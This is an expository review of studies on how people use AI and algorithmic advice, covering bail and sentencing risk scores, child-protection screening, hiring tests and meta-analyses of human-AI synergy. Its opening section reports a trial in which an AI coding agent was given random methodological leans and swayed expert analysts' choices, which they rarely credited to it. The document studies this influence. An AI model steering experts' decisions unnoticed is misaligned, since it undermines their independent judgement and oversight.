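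Selective acceptance protects the public from some faulty recommendations, but it also prevents a fair algorithm from correcting a biased officer.

### Judgement calls with no right answer

The error counts so far require a right answer, or at least an answer from an expert panel, and much professional work has neither. An economist who evaluates a farm programme must decide what to measure and which farms to compare, and another competent economist might decide differently. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that an AI agent does the calculations while the expert makes these decisions.

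In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in a randomized trial. Fifty analysts experienced in causal inference (using data to estimate what caused what) worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They had to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend what to do with it.

The analysts faced four methodological decisions, each with two defensible options. For example, they could measure crop yield per hectare or relative to operating costs, and compare farms by adjusting for differences in level or by using difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The analysts didn't know this. The agent made the best honest case for its option. According to Mediafax's *Agenții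 AI pot influența judecata experților*, it had instructions not to distort the data and to change its position if the evidence contradicted it.

The coin flip lets researchers measure influence without knowing which option is better. Suppose 90% of analysts would choose yield per hectare without an agent. Half of them get an agent that favours it and half get one that favours the alternative. If the agents have no influence, analysts match their agent 90% of the time in the first half and 10% in the second, or 50% overall. The overall rate is still 50% whatever the analysts prefer, so any reliable departure from it must come from the agent.

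The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, but this overstates the agent's influence because some would have chosen that option anyway. The coin flip changed the probability of choosing a given option by 72 percentage points, which is a better measure. If no analyst chose an option just to oppose the agent, the agent's lean determined 72% of the decisions. In the other 28%, the analysts would have made the same choice either way and matched the agent half the time by chance, which accounts for the remaining 14 points.

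Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports that the rate ranged from 81% for the decision about which farms to include to 92% for the decision about the measure of productivity, so one unusually obscure question does not explain the result.

Some analysts had already taken a side before the agent argued for one. Even these analysts switched 60% of the time when the agent favoured the other side, compared with 6% when it agreed with them.

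The effect on the final recommendation was weaker. Mediafax reports that 54% of analysts recommended extending the programme when the agent favoured this, and 36% when it did not. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that the effect on the overall recommendation was not statistically significant at the usual threshold in the main analysis (p = 0.069), even with a one-sided test.

But the numbers the analysts had at that stage depended on their earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers could predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the programme from which way the agent leaned on the four methodological decisions alone. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. An organization that leaves the final decision to a person may therefore miss much of the agent's influence, because the agent has already affected the evidence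 for that decision.

### What the analysts' own accounts left out

After the task, the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices. Seventy-seven percent repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

The analysts may still have known that the agent influenced them. People asked why they chose a method usually give the reason for it and leave out who suggested it, and most analysts accurately remembered what they had decided. But a reader would have learned very little from their written justifications about which choices the agent had shaped.

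TecnoAndroid also objects that following a sound argument is not the same as giving up one's judgement. Each option was defensible, so no single choice was a mistake. But the arguments for the other option were also sound, so analysts who weighed both would have had little reason to side with the coin flip so consistently. They seem to have judged whether the agent's case was good enough without looking for an equally good case against it.

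If 20 teams of analysts use the same model and each choose the method it recommends, their results will tend to agree, and a reader may mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. The evidence can then look stronger than it is, even if every team chose a defensible method.

The researchers made the agents' leans strong so that they could measure the effect, which may be smaller in ordinary use. They tested one task and one model, Claude Opus 4.8. Their proposed remedies include having the agent argue for both options and having it ask for the expert's view before giving its own. The trial did not test the first remedy, since every agent had a lean. The second may not be enough, because most analysts who had taken a side gave it up when the agent disagreed.

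The trial is not evidence that the analysts would have done better alone. Another 11 analysts chose to work without an agent, and 6 of them made serious methodological errors, compared with 3 of the 50 who used one. The 11 also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes against 65. They had less experience on average, so the difference may not be due to the agent.

### Errors and cases that the researchers chose

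In most of these experiments, the researchers chose how often the AI would be wrong, and this choice largely determines whether it appears to help. By Jabbour and colleagues' figures, clinicians would gain 2.9 points if every prediction came from the standard model and lose 11.3 if every prediction were biased, so the gains and losses cancel when about 20% of predictions are biased. The AI would look useful in an experiment with fewer biased predictions and harmful in one with more, even if clinicians responded to each kind of prediction in the same way.

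Published experiments vary widely in how often the AI's advice is wrong. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, doctors read 16 written cases, and in eight of them the AI's list of ten possible diagnoses omitted the right one. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, a limitation its authors acknowledge. The second experiment could therefore show that clinicians accept good advice, but not whether they would reject bad advice.

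The error rate may also change how people behave. A doctor has reason to become suspicious when three of six recommendations are wrong, but may stop checking after seeing hundreds of correct predictions in a row. The short experiments could therefore underestimate how often professionals accept rare errors in practice.

Having few cases limits a study's conclusions as much as having few participants does. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, 50 US doctors judged a video of a patient with chest pain, either a white man or a Black woman, before and after receiving AI help. Even a large difference between the two groups would not show whether race or sex was responsible, or whether the result would hold for a patient with a different complaint.

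Written cases also contain only the facts that someone else has already collected and chosen to include, so the experiment cannot show whether a prediction makes doctors ask fewer questions or order fewer tests. Participants might also be less careful than they would be at work, because a wrong diagnosis harms nobody.

Agarwal and colleagues could check for this last problem. Their participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients, and paying some of them for accuracy did not significantly change the results, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain why they failed to benefit from the AI. Most of the other experiments had no comparable record of decisions in live cases.

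## Field studies of courts, child protection and hiring

In a field study, researchers examine decisions that judges, social workers or managers made about real people. A wrong decision can put someone in jail or leave a child in danger, and the person deciding often has information about the case that the algorithm lacks. Many of these decision-makers have used the same tool for years, so researchers can see whether its influence lasts. The main drawback is that researchers often cannot tell which decisions were right.

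### Decisions that nobody can check

Researchers can check a judge's decision to release a defendant, but not a decision to detain one, because a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date. Employers have the same difficulty, since they never learn how well rejected applicants would have done the job. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

Seeing outcomes only for released defendants can bias estimates of risk, because the judge may have had good reasons for choosing whom to release. Suppose 100 defendants have the same high risk score. The judge releases 40 of them after hearing from their employers or families, and 10 of the 40 (25%) miss court. If half of the 60 jailed defendants would also have missed court, the true rate for all 100 is 40%. A researcher who sees only the released defendants may conclude that the jailed defendants had a risk of just 25%, rather than 50%.

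Random assignment of the score solves part of this problem, as Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues show in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025). If a court shows the judge a score in a randomly chosen half of cases, both halves contain about the same share of people who would behave well if released. Suppose each half has 100 defendants:

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
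| Released and behaved well | 58 | 56 |
| Released and reoffended | 17 | 14 |
| Detained, outcome unknown | 25 | 30 |

With the score, the judge makes 3 fewer wrong releases. She also releases 2 fewer people who behave well, so she must detain 2 more people unnecessarily. Nobody knows the total number of mistakes in either half, but the half with the score has 1 fewer. Someone who considers an unnecessary detention twice as bad as a wrong release would prefer the judge to work without the score. The calculation assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. That would be false if, for example, defendants behaved differently because the judge had told them their score.

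Many courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, which offers another solution. Suppose a strict judge releases 70 of 100 defendants and 14 of them miss court, while a lenient judge releases 90 of a comparable 100 and 22 miss court. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would have, then the 20 additional defendants account for the 8 additional people who miss court. Defendants whom only the strict judge would detain thus miss court 40% of the time.

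When a law introduces a score, researchers can compare decisions made before and after the law takes effect. Policing or other laws may change at the same time, so stronger studies also follow a group that the new law did not cover.

### Kentucky and Virginia

In 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when they set bail. Over the next few months, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to a study by Megan Stevenson that The Intercept (2020) describes. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the increase had disappeared, a decline that an experiment lasting a few months would have missed. Stevenson attributes it to judges returning to their old habits. Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* adds that later legal changes gave judges more freedom to ignore the recommendations,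 so habit may not be the whole explanation.

Virginia added a risk score to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felonies in the early 2000s. The guidelines recommended diversion, a punishment other than jail or prison, for defendants who scored below a cutoff. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it, who were almost equally risky but received no recommendation for diversion. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation therefore influenced judges, but they diverted fewer than half of the defendants who received it.

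The risk score changed who went to prison but not how many people did. Sentences became longer for defendants with high scores and shorter for those with low scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that crime fell, as it should have if the score had helped judges imprison the people most likely to reoffend. Judges also seemed to use the score less over time.

One reason is that judges were lenient with young defendants. Youth is among the best predictors of reoffending, so young people tend to have high scores, but courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. Introducing the score raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, the increase was 15 points.

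These overrides are hard to classify as mistakes. A judge who diverts a 19-year-old with a high risk score from prison may agree that he is likely to reoffend but think prison is the wrong punishment. Calling the override under-reliance assumes preventing crime is the judge's only aim. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that the pattern of overrides suggests judges had other objectives.

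### The same score for black and white defendants

Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in Virginia as a whole, although they could not rule out a moderate increase in black defendants' sentences. Disparities did grow in the courts where the score had the most influence. This was partly because black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges were more lenient to white defendants with high scores than to black defendants with the same scores.

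*If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found a similar pattern in Kentucky. When the tool rated defendants as a moderate risk, judges were more likely to reject the recommendation for leniency if the defendant was black. Stevenson, quoted in Criminal Legal News, said that judges interpreted "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and higher risk for black ones.

The disparity is in the same direction as the gap that Green and Chen found among online workers. But a judge sees more than a score, and two defendants with the same score may differ in ways that the researchers' data do not record. Experiments in which participants see only a written profile isolate the effect of race better, while the court studies show that the disparity also occurs in decisions that affect people's liberty.

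### Whether judges' overrides beat the algorithm

An override could improve on the algorithm's recommendation if the judge has information that the algorithm lacks. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested this with bail decisions in a US city, using differences between judges to deal with the missing outcomes. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than rejecting recommendations at random.

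The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and overreacted less to striking events. Banning overrides would therefore improve most judges' decisions but worsen those of the best judges. A court that wanted to give discretion only to the best judges would need enough past cases to identify them.

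### The Dane County trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment in live hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Researchers from Harvard's Access to Justice Lab randomly selected half of defendants' first hearings, and the judicial officer (called a commissioner), the prosecutor and the defence lawyer received the assessment only in that half. The commissioner chose between a signature bond, which lets a defendant go without paying anything, and cash bail, which requires a deposit first.

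The assessment uses nine facts about a defendant, including their age and criminal history but not their race or gender. It gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a warning flag for violent crime. A fixed formula turns these into a recommendation, which the commissioner could reject. PBS Wisconsin describes a hearing for a man who had three pending cases and had missed a court date. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash bail. The commissioner called it a close decision and ordered a signature bond, in line with the assessment.

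Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report the final results. Commissioners moved modestly towards the recommendations. These are their decisions for defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime:

| | Signature bond | Cash bail up to $500 | Higher cash bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the assessment | 58% | 19% | 23% |
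| With the assessment | 45% | 30% | 25% |

The changed decisions had no detectable effect on what happened afterwards. Across all cases, 28% of defendants in the half with the assessment were linked to new criminal activity, compared with 27% in the other half, a difference that could be due to chance. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly between the halves either.

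Ben-Michael and colleagues used interim data on 1,891 first arrests to test whether the assessment made the judge's decisions more accurate. The judge disagreed with the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when it was hidden and 24.5% when it was shown. The judge required cash bail about equally often without the assessment (25.2% of cases) and with it (25.6%). The researchers found no significant change in wrong releases, unnecessary cash bail or the two combined.

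Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate that always following the assessment, which recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, would have imposed bail unnecessarily on more people than the judge did. The judge made every decision, so the researchers could only estimate a range for how well the assessment would have performed alone. For new crimes, the judge was clearly better only if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. At lower ratios, the data do not show which was better. The recommendations of Llama 3, a language model given the same facts, were also harsher than the judge's decisions.

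This is compatible with the finding by Angelova and colleagues that most judges do worse than an algorithm. Their study compared judges with the algorithm at the same release rate, which tests who is better at ranking defendants by risk. An algorithm can rank defendants better than a judge does and still impose bail unnecessarily on more people if its cutoff is too strict.

### Why better bail decisions might not have mattered

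Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations for the lack of effect. The scores may not have predicted behavior well enough, since defendants with high scores for missing court were only modestly more likely to miss it. Cash bail also seems to have deterred only about 5% of defendants. The other 95% would have behaved the same way, well or badly, whichever kind of bail they received.

If cash bail prevents few offences, even accurate decisions might achieve little. Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as correct when the defendant would have offended after release on a signature bond, even if cash bail would not have prevented the offence. In the first analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Imai and colleagues divided defendants into those whom a stricter decision would stop from offending, those who would offend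 anyway, and those who would not offend under either decision. This comes closer to measuring whether a decision does any good, but it needs stronger assumptions because nobody can observe how one defendant would behave under both decisions.

Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that the county would provide the assessment for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020, four years before Griffin and colleagues reported the final results.

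### How a trial can change the response it measures

In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) argue that trials of this kind may not show what would happen if a court adopted the score for every case. In the data that Imai and colleagues analysed, a single judge saw the score only in even-numbered cases. Judges like to be consistent, so a judge who sees the score in only half her cases may give it little weight in any of them.

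Suppose that, without seeing the score, a judge would release 10 of every 100 defendants for whom it recommends cash bail. If she follows the score in 40% of those 10 cases when she sees scores in half her caseload, the trial shows a rise in cash bail of 4 percentage points. If she would follow it in 60% of them when she saw a score in every case, full adoption would raise cash bail by 6 points.

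The error can also go the other way. A judge may act on only a limited number of high-risk warnings, so she would follow a smaller share if she received twice as many. She may also lose trust in a score after seeing it make mistakes, as participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments did, so her response may depend on which model the researchers chose.

Imai and colleagues tested whether seeing a score in one case affected decisions in later cases, and found no sign that it did. Raji and Liu reply that the test changed only the order of the cases. The share of cases with a score was always about half, so the test could not detect whether that share affected decisions.

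Raji and Liu also simulated several judges with data from the trial. Changing how often each judge saw the score altered the estimated effect by up to ten times for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. The simulation shows how much the trial's design could matter. It is not evidence that the real judge behaved this way, because Raji and Liu programmed the simulated judges to respond to how often they saw the score. Researchers could test this by giving some judges the score in every case, others in half and others in none, but they would need many more judges.

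The scores could also affect the comparison group. A judge who learns from them which facts predict reoffending may apply that knowledge to cases without a score, just as participants in Green and Chen's Update condition made better first estimates. This would make decisions in the two halves of the trial more alike, so the trial would underestimate the score's effect.

### Child protection: wrong scores and a randomised trial

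A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed researchers to test whether professionals follow wrong predictions. When someone calls the county's hotline to report suspected child abuse or neglect, a screener decides whether the county should investigate. An algorithm helps by scoring the risk to the child. For a time, the system miscalculated some of its inputs, so screeners saw wrong scores for some families without being told.

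De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova worked out what the scores should have been and published the results in 2020 as *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Screeners had changed their decisions after the tool was introduced, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This is good evidence that professionals do not inevitably defer to an algorithm.

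The screeners may have rejected more wrong scores than right ones without knowing that any were wrong. Someone who gives the score some weight but relies mainly on the caller's account will do this, because the account tends to agree with the right score. This still protects families, but only when the screener has another good source of information, and participants in Green and Chen's experiments had almost none.

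In *Better Together?* (2025), Grimon and Mills report a randomised trial in child protection. Social workers met in groups to discuss each report about a family. One of them looked up the family in the tool and read out the family's risk scores. For families in the control group, the tool showed no scores. The researchers assigned whole households, identifying each by the mother because other members often moved. A household stayed in the same group throughout the trial, even if it was reported again.

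Grimon and Mills found fewer hospital admissions for child injuries among families whose scores the workers could see. A hospital treats an injured child whether or not the agency has investigated the family, so the selective labels problem affects this outcome much less than it affects missed court dates. Injury admissions also measure harm to children directly, rather than whether workers agreed with a prediction. But Raji and Liu's criticism applies here too, because the same workers saw scores for some families and not for others, and they knew about the trial.

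### Hiring managers who overrule a test

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test sorted applicants into green, yellow and red, with green the most promising. Managers could still hire any applicant. The researchers counted it as an exception when, for example, a manager hired a yellow applicant over an available green one.

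Among managers with similar applicants, those who made exceptions more often tended to hire workers who left sooner. They should have hired better workers if their exceptions reflected useful knowledge from interviews. Raji and Liu point out that studies like this treat each manager's exception rate as a fixed trait, when it may also depend on how the firm introduced the test.

Hoffman and colleagues could also observe some of the missing outcomes, because the firm later hired some of the green applicants whom managers had passed over. These applicants tended to stay longer than the yellow applicants whom managers had chosen ahead of them. The green applicants whom the firm never hired may have been different, so the comparison may not apply to them. Length of stay is also a narrow measure of success. A manager may have accepted a higher chance that someone would leave in return for better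 work, although the researchers found no sign that exceptions led to better work.

### Why people ignore scores as well as follow them

In many of the laboratory experiments in earlier sections, people accepted wrong predictions too readily. In the field, people ignore predictions at least as often as they follow them too closely. In Harris County, Texas, judges departed from recommendations to release defendants up to 66% of the time, according to court findings that *Judging Risk* describes. *Man and machine* concludes that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Simulations had predicted much larger effects. Stevenson and Doleac cite one by Kleinberg and colleagues in which an algorithm cut crime by up to 24% without jailing more people, but the simulation assumed that the algorithm would make the decisions.

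An override rate alone does not measure how much a score influences decisions, and a high rate does not mean that people are making mistakes, as the call screeners in Allegheny County show. The hiring results and the finding that most judges' overrides are no better than random are better evidence that people often reject predictions they should accept.

Incentives explain part of this. Online participants usually earn the same for avoiding either kind of error. A judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime may face public anger, but few people notice when a judge jails someone who would have behaved well. Many judges in Virginia described this imbalance to Stevenson and Doleac. Judges also have trouble learning whether they detain too many people because, like researchers, they can't observe how the people they detained would have behaved if released.

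A recommendation can change these incentives by giving the judge something else to blame. Albright compared Kentucky cases with and without a recommendation. A recommendation for lenient bail made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the predictions had not changed, so the judges were responding to the recommendation rather than to new information about risk. Albright's results fit the idea that judges feared blame less when they could point to official advice.

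Accountability does not necessarily make judges more accurate. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before the vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct before trial hardly changed. The judges followed the algorithm more when it recommended the politically safer choice, whether or not that choice was more likely to be right. This would not be visible in an average override rate, because a judge can follow most recommendations to detain and reject most recommendations to release.

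Judges may also worry about their own standing. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) points out that scores that misrepresent risk can undermine the legitimacy of the officials who use them. Judges have to justify their decisions to the defendant and the public, so they may be reluctant to rely on a score that doesn't seem to fit the person in court.

Professionals who have information that the algorithm lacks may be tempted to override it too often. A manager who likes an applicant after an interview may treat that impression as proof that the test is wrong, although many people interview well and then leave within months. To check whether overrides are worthwhile, an organisation can ask staff to record what they know that the algorithm does not, then compare the results for each kind of reason. Where the outcomes of rejected cases are missing, it would also need to assign some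 borderline cases at random.

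## Meta-analyses: what the experiments show when pooled

Similar experiments have given very different results. Bansal and colleagues' participants judged beer reviews more accurately with a model's help than either people or the model did alone, but Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists gained nothing on average from an AI that was better than most of them. Researchers use meta-analyses to combine many experiments, estimate the average effect, and look for differences between the experiments that could explain why their results vary. The meta-analysis that found an average weight of advice of 0.39 pooled measurements of how far people move towards advice. Others pool measurements of how well people perform with an AI's help.

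*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The search found 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. These papers reported 106 experiments, which yielded 370 effect sizes because many had several conditions or measures.

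They put the results on one scale using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If people alone average 60% and the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, a g of 0.64 means people with the AI average 66.4%.

| | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation (compared with the person alone) | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
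| Synergy (compared with the better of the person and the AI) | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Synergy where the person was better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Synergy where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better with an AI than without one (augmentation), but the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (negative synergy). The synergy estimate stayed between −0.28 and −0.19 whichever single paper Vaccaro and colleagues removed. The augmentation estimate may be too high, because smaller experiments tended to report larger gains, which can happen when small experiments with disappointing results go unpublished.

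Neither average is a good guide to how any particular system will perform. Chance accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the synergy results, so differences between the experiments affect the results. The same value of g can also represent different practical gains. An improvement of 5 percentage points is a g of 1 if the standard deviation is 5 points, but only 0.33 if it is 15.

### Who is better at the task alone

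Whether people or the AI performed better alone made the largest difference to synergy. In the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, both tasks had the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time. Only the bird task produced synergy. People scored 81% alone on the bird images, better than the AI, and 90% with its help. On the fake hotel reviews they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score.

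The potential for synergy was about the same in both tasks. If the person's errors and the AI's were independent, someone who always knew which of the two to believe would score 95% on the bird task and 88% on the review task, about 14 or 15 points above the better of the two alone. People working with the AI gained 9 of those points on the bird task but scored 4 points below the AI alone on the review task.

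Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Choosing at random between the two answers would have given 77% for birds, the average of 81% and 73%, so it cannot explain that result. But the loss when the AI is stronger may have another explanation. In Amin and colleagues' model, synergy disappears once the AI is sufficiently better than the person, even though people use its evidence in the same way throughout. We cannot tell from the pooled results which explanation is right, because they contain average scores and no record of which predictions people followed.

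They also don't show that relative ability caused the difference, because the experiments in which people alone outperformed the algorithm also involved different tasks and participants from the rest. Cabrera and colleagues' comparison holds more constant, but spotting a fake review still differs from recognizing a bird in many ways.

Synergy also varied with the type of task, averaging −0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options and 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. However, the interval for creation tasks ran from −0.09 to 0.48, and only 34 of the 370 effect sizes came from these tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work gains because it mixes parts that need a person's insight with routine parts that an AI can do well. Researchers assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance in only three experiments, where synergy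 averaged 0.22. The interval for that average, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to support a conclusion.

### Explanations compared with predictions alone

Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference in synergy or augmentation between experiments that showed explanations and those that did not. They also found none between experiments with and without a display of the AI's confidence. They suggest that researchers put less effort into explanations and confidence displays and more into studying how to divide work between people and AI. Because the comparison is between different experiments, other differences between them could hide an effect of explanations.

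*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) more directly compared people in the same experiment who saw a prediction with or without an explanation. It pooled nine articles on classification tasks. People who saw a prediction and an explanation did better than people with no AI, with an effect size of 0.59 (95% interval 0.39 to 0.79). They did only slightly better than people who saw just the prediction, with an effect size of 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

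The second result comes from 11 comparisons with 999 participants. Two of the comparisons tested confidence ratings, which the researchers counted as explanations. Results ranged from −0.55, in a task about predicting reoffending, to 1.36, in a very small experiment on choosing insulin doses. Schemmer and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new experiment could be between −0.59 and 0.74, so explanations may matter in some experiments even though the average effect is near zero.

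They also found that people gained much more from an AI with explanations when the data were text (0.72) than when they were tables (0.01). In seven of the eight comparisons with tables, participants predicted how defendants would behave, which nobody does very well. In the eighth, they predicted people's incomes, and the gain was 0.78. The overall gain with tables may therefore have been small because crime is hard to predict, not because the data were in tables. The text results are also less varied than they look, since 14 of the 23 came from the experiments by Bansal and colleagues.

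Later experiments have not changed the main conclusion. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 27 articles, triple the earlier number, with 7,706 participants in the comparison between predictions with and without explanations. Explanations added a small gain, which did not depend significantly on whether they showed influential features, similar examples or counterfactuals. Studies with a higher risk of bias, meaning flaws in design or reporting that could distort the results, tended to report larger gains, so even this small average benefit may be partly an artefact.

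### Explanations with outcome feedback

People might need practice to use an explanation well. Someone who learns the right answer after each case can find out what the explanations look like when the AI is wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that most experiments did not give people this chance. They checked whether participants received outcome feedback in the experiments from the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had collected. A typical study had one session, 30 cases, no practice and no feedback.

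| Synergy (95% interval) | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Experiments with explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Synergy was clearly negative in experiments that gave explanations without feedback. It was positive on average in experiments that gave both, but the interval includes zero, so the data do not establish that the combination produces synergy. The evidence that these two groups differ is stronger, although the interval for the difference also reaches zero (0.60, from 0 to 0.94). In experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

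Participants received feedback in only 10 of the 74 papers, and none of the papers randomized who received it. The positive estimate is based on 24 effect sizes, and only four of the ten papers combined feedback with explanations. In one of those four, Bansal and colleagues deliberately chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as people, which makes synergy easier to achieve. Their participants achieved it with or without explanations. The apparent benefit of feedback may therefore partly reflect how researchers selected the cases. The direction of the results did not change when Berger and colleagues added each of the other recorded characteristics to their analysis in turn, but with so few papers this check cannot rule out the problem.

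Experiments outside the pooled analysis also give reasons for doubt. Marusich and colleagues told every participant the right answer after each case, yet explanations from a language model still made no reliable difference to accuracy. People who read persuasive explanations were less likely to outperform the AI than people who saw only its prediction. Green and Chen's participants did worse with feedback than with the prediction alone, because single outcomes are a poor guide to risk.

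Berger and colleagues accept that feedback helps only when it is accurate and prompt and when something in the case indicates whether the AI is right. In three datasets they examined, which recorded every answer in order, participants learned to side with a more accurate AI only when the cases contained useful signals. Researchers could test whether explanations need feedback to work only by varying both in the same experiment and measuring performance after people have had time to learn.

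### Newer experiments with generative AI

The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in 2024 mostly tested conventional models. The same three researchers have since built a meta-analysis that covers only generative AI and updates itself as new papers appear. AI agents search for papers, decide which ones qualify and extract the numbers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the results as of 26 October 2026, from 420 papers and 1,955 effect sizes.

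| | Conventional AI (mostly), 2020–2023 | Generative AI, to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Synergy | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The same pattern appears in an almost entirely different set of papers, which is good evidence that it was not peculiar to older models. The intervals overlap, so the figures do not show that synergy has become harder to achieve. The newer synergy estimate comes from only the 54 of 451 experiments that measured the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without eight unusual ones. In the other 397, we cannot tell whether the person added anything to what the AI would have done alone.

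People gained more from AI systems that explained their answers (p = 0.002). This may not conflict with the earlier meta-analyses, because augmentation compares people who have an AI with people who have none, so the larger gain could come from better answers as well as from the explanations. Augmentation and synergy were both higher when the person and the AI divided the work. Vaccaro and colleagues treat all these differences as ideas for new experiments, because they tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, and the characteristics overlap. For example, the AI's lead over people was mostly in decision tasks, so the effects of task type and relative ability are hard to separate.

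The automated method could also have introduced errors. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each stage themselves, and used a model from a different company to check further samples. Its decisions matched 90% of those made from abstracts and 83% of those made from full papers, and it found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. They still call for larger independent checks.

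Pooling helps less when there are few comparable studies. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten peer-reviewed studies that compared clinicians with and without a language model, but could pool only two on the accuracy of diagnosis or interpretation. Clinicians with the model were right 1.59 times as often, but the interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, which is compatible with almost any effect. In studies that also tested the AI alone, clinicians working with the AI did not always do better than the AI by itself.

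### When the AI is the stronger party

The results from 2020 to 2023 are hardest to apply where AI has since become much better than people. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of a system that diagnoses patients by asking questions and ordering tests, one step at a time. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) reports that the system was 83.2% accurate on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist doctors. On emergency cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%. The doctors could consult reference materials, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, but both they and the system worked on simulated cases.

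A lead this large leaves little room for synergy. On the journal cases, the AI is wrong 16.8% of the time. If its errors and the doctors' are independent, a doctor would know the right diagnosis in 36.1% of those cases, or about 6% of all cases. A doctor who corrected the AI in that 6% but also rejected 1 in 14 of its right diagnoses would do no better than the AI alone. The possible gain is probably even smaller, because cases the AI gets wrong are likely to be hard for doctors too.

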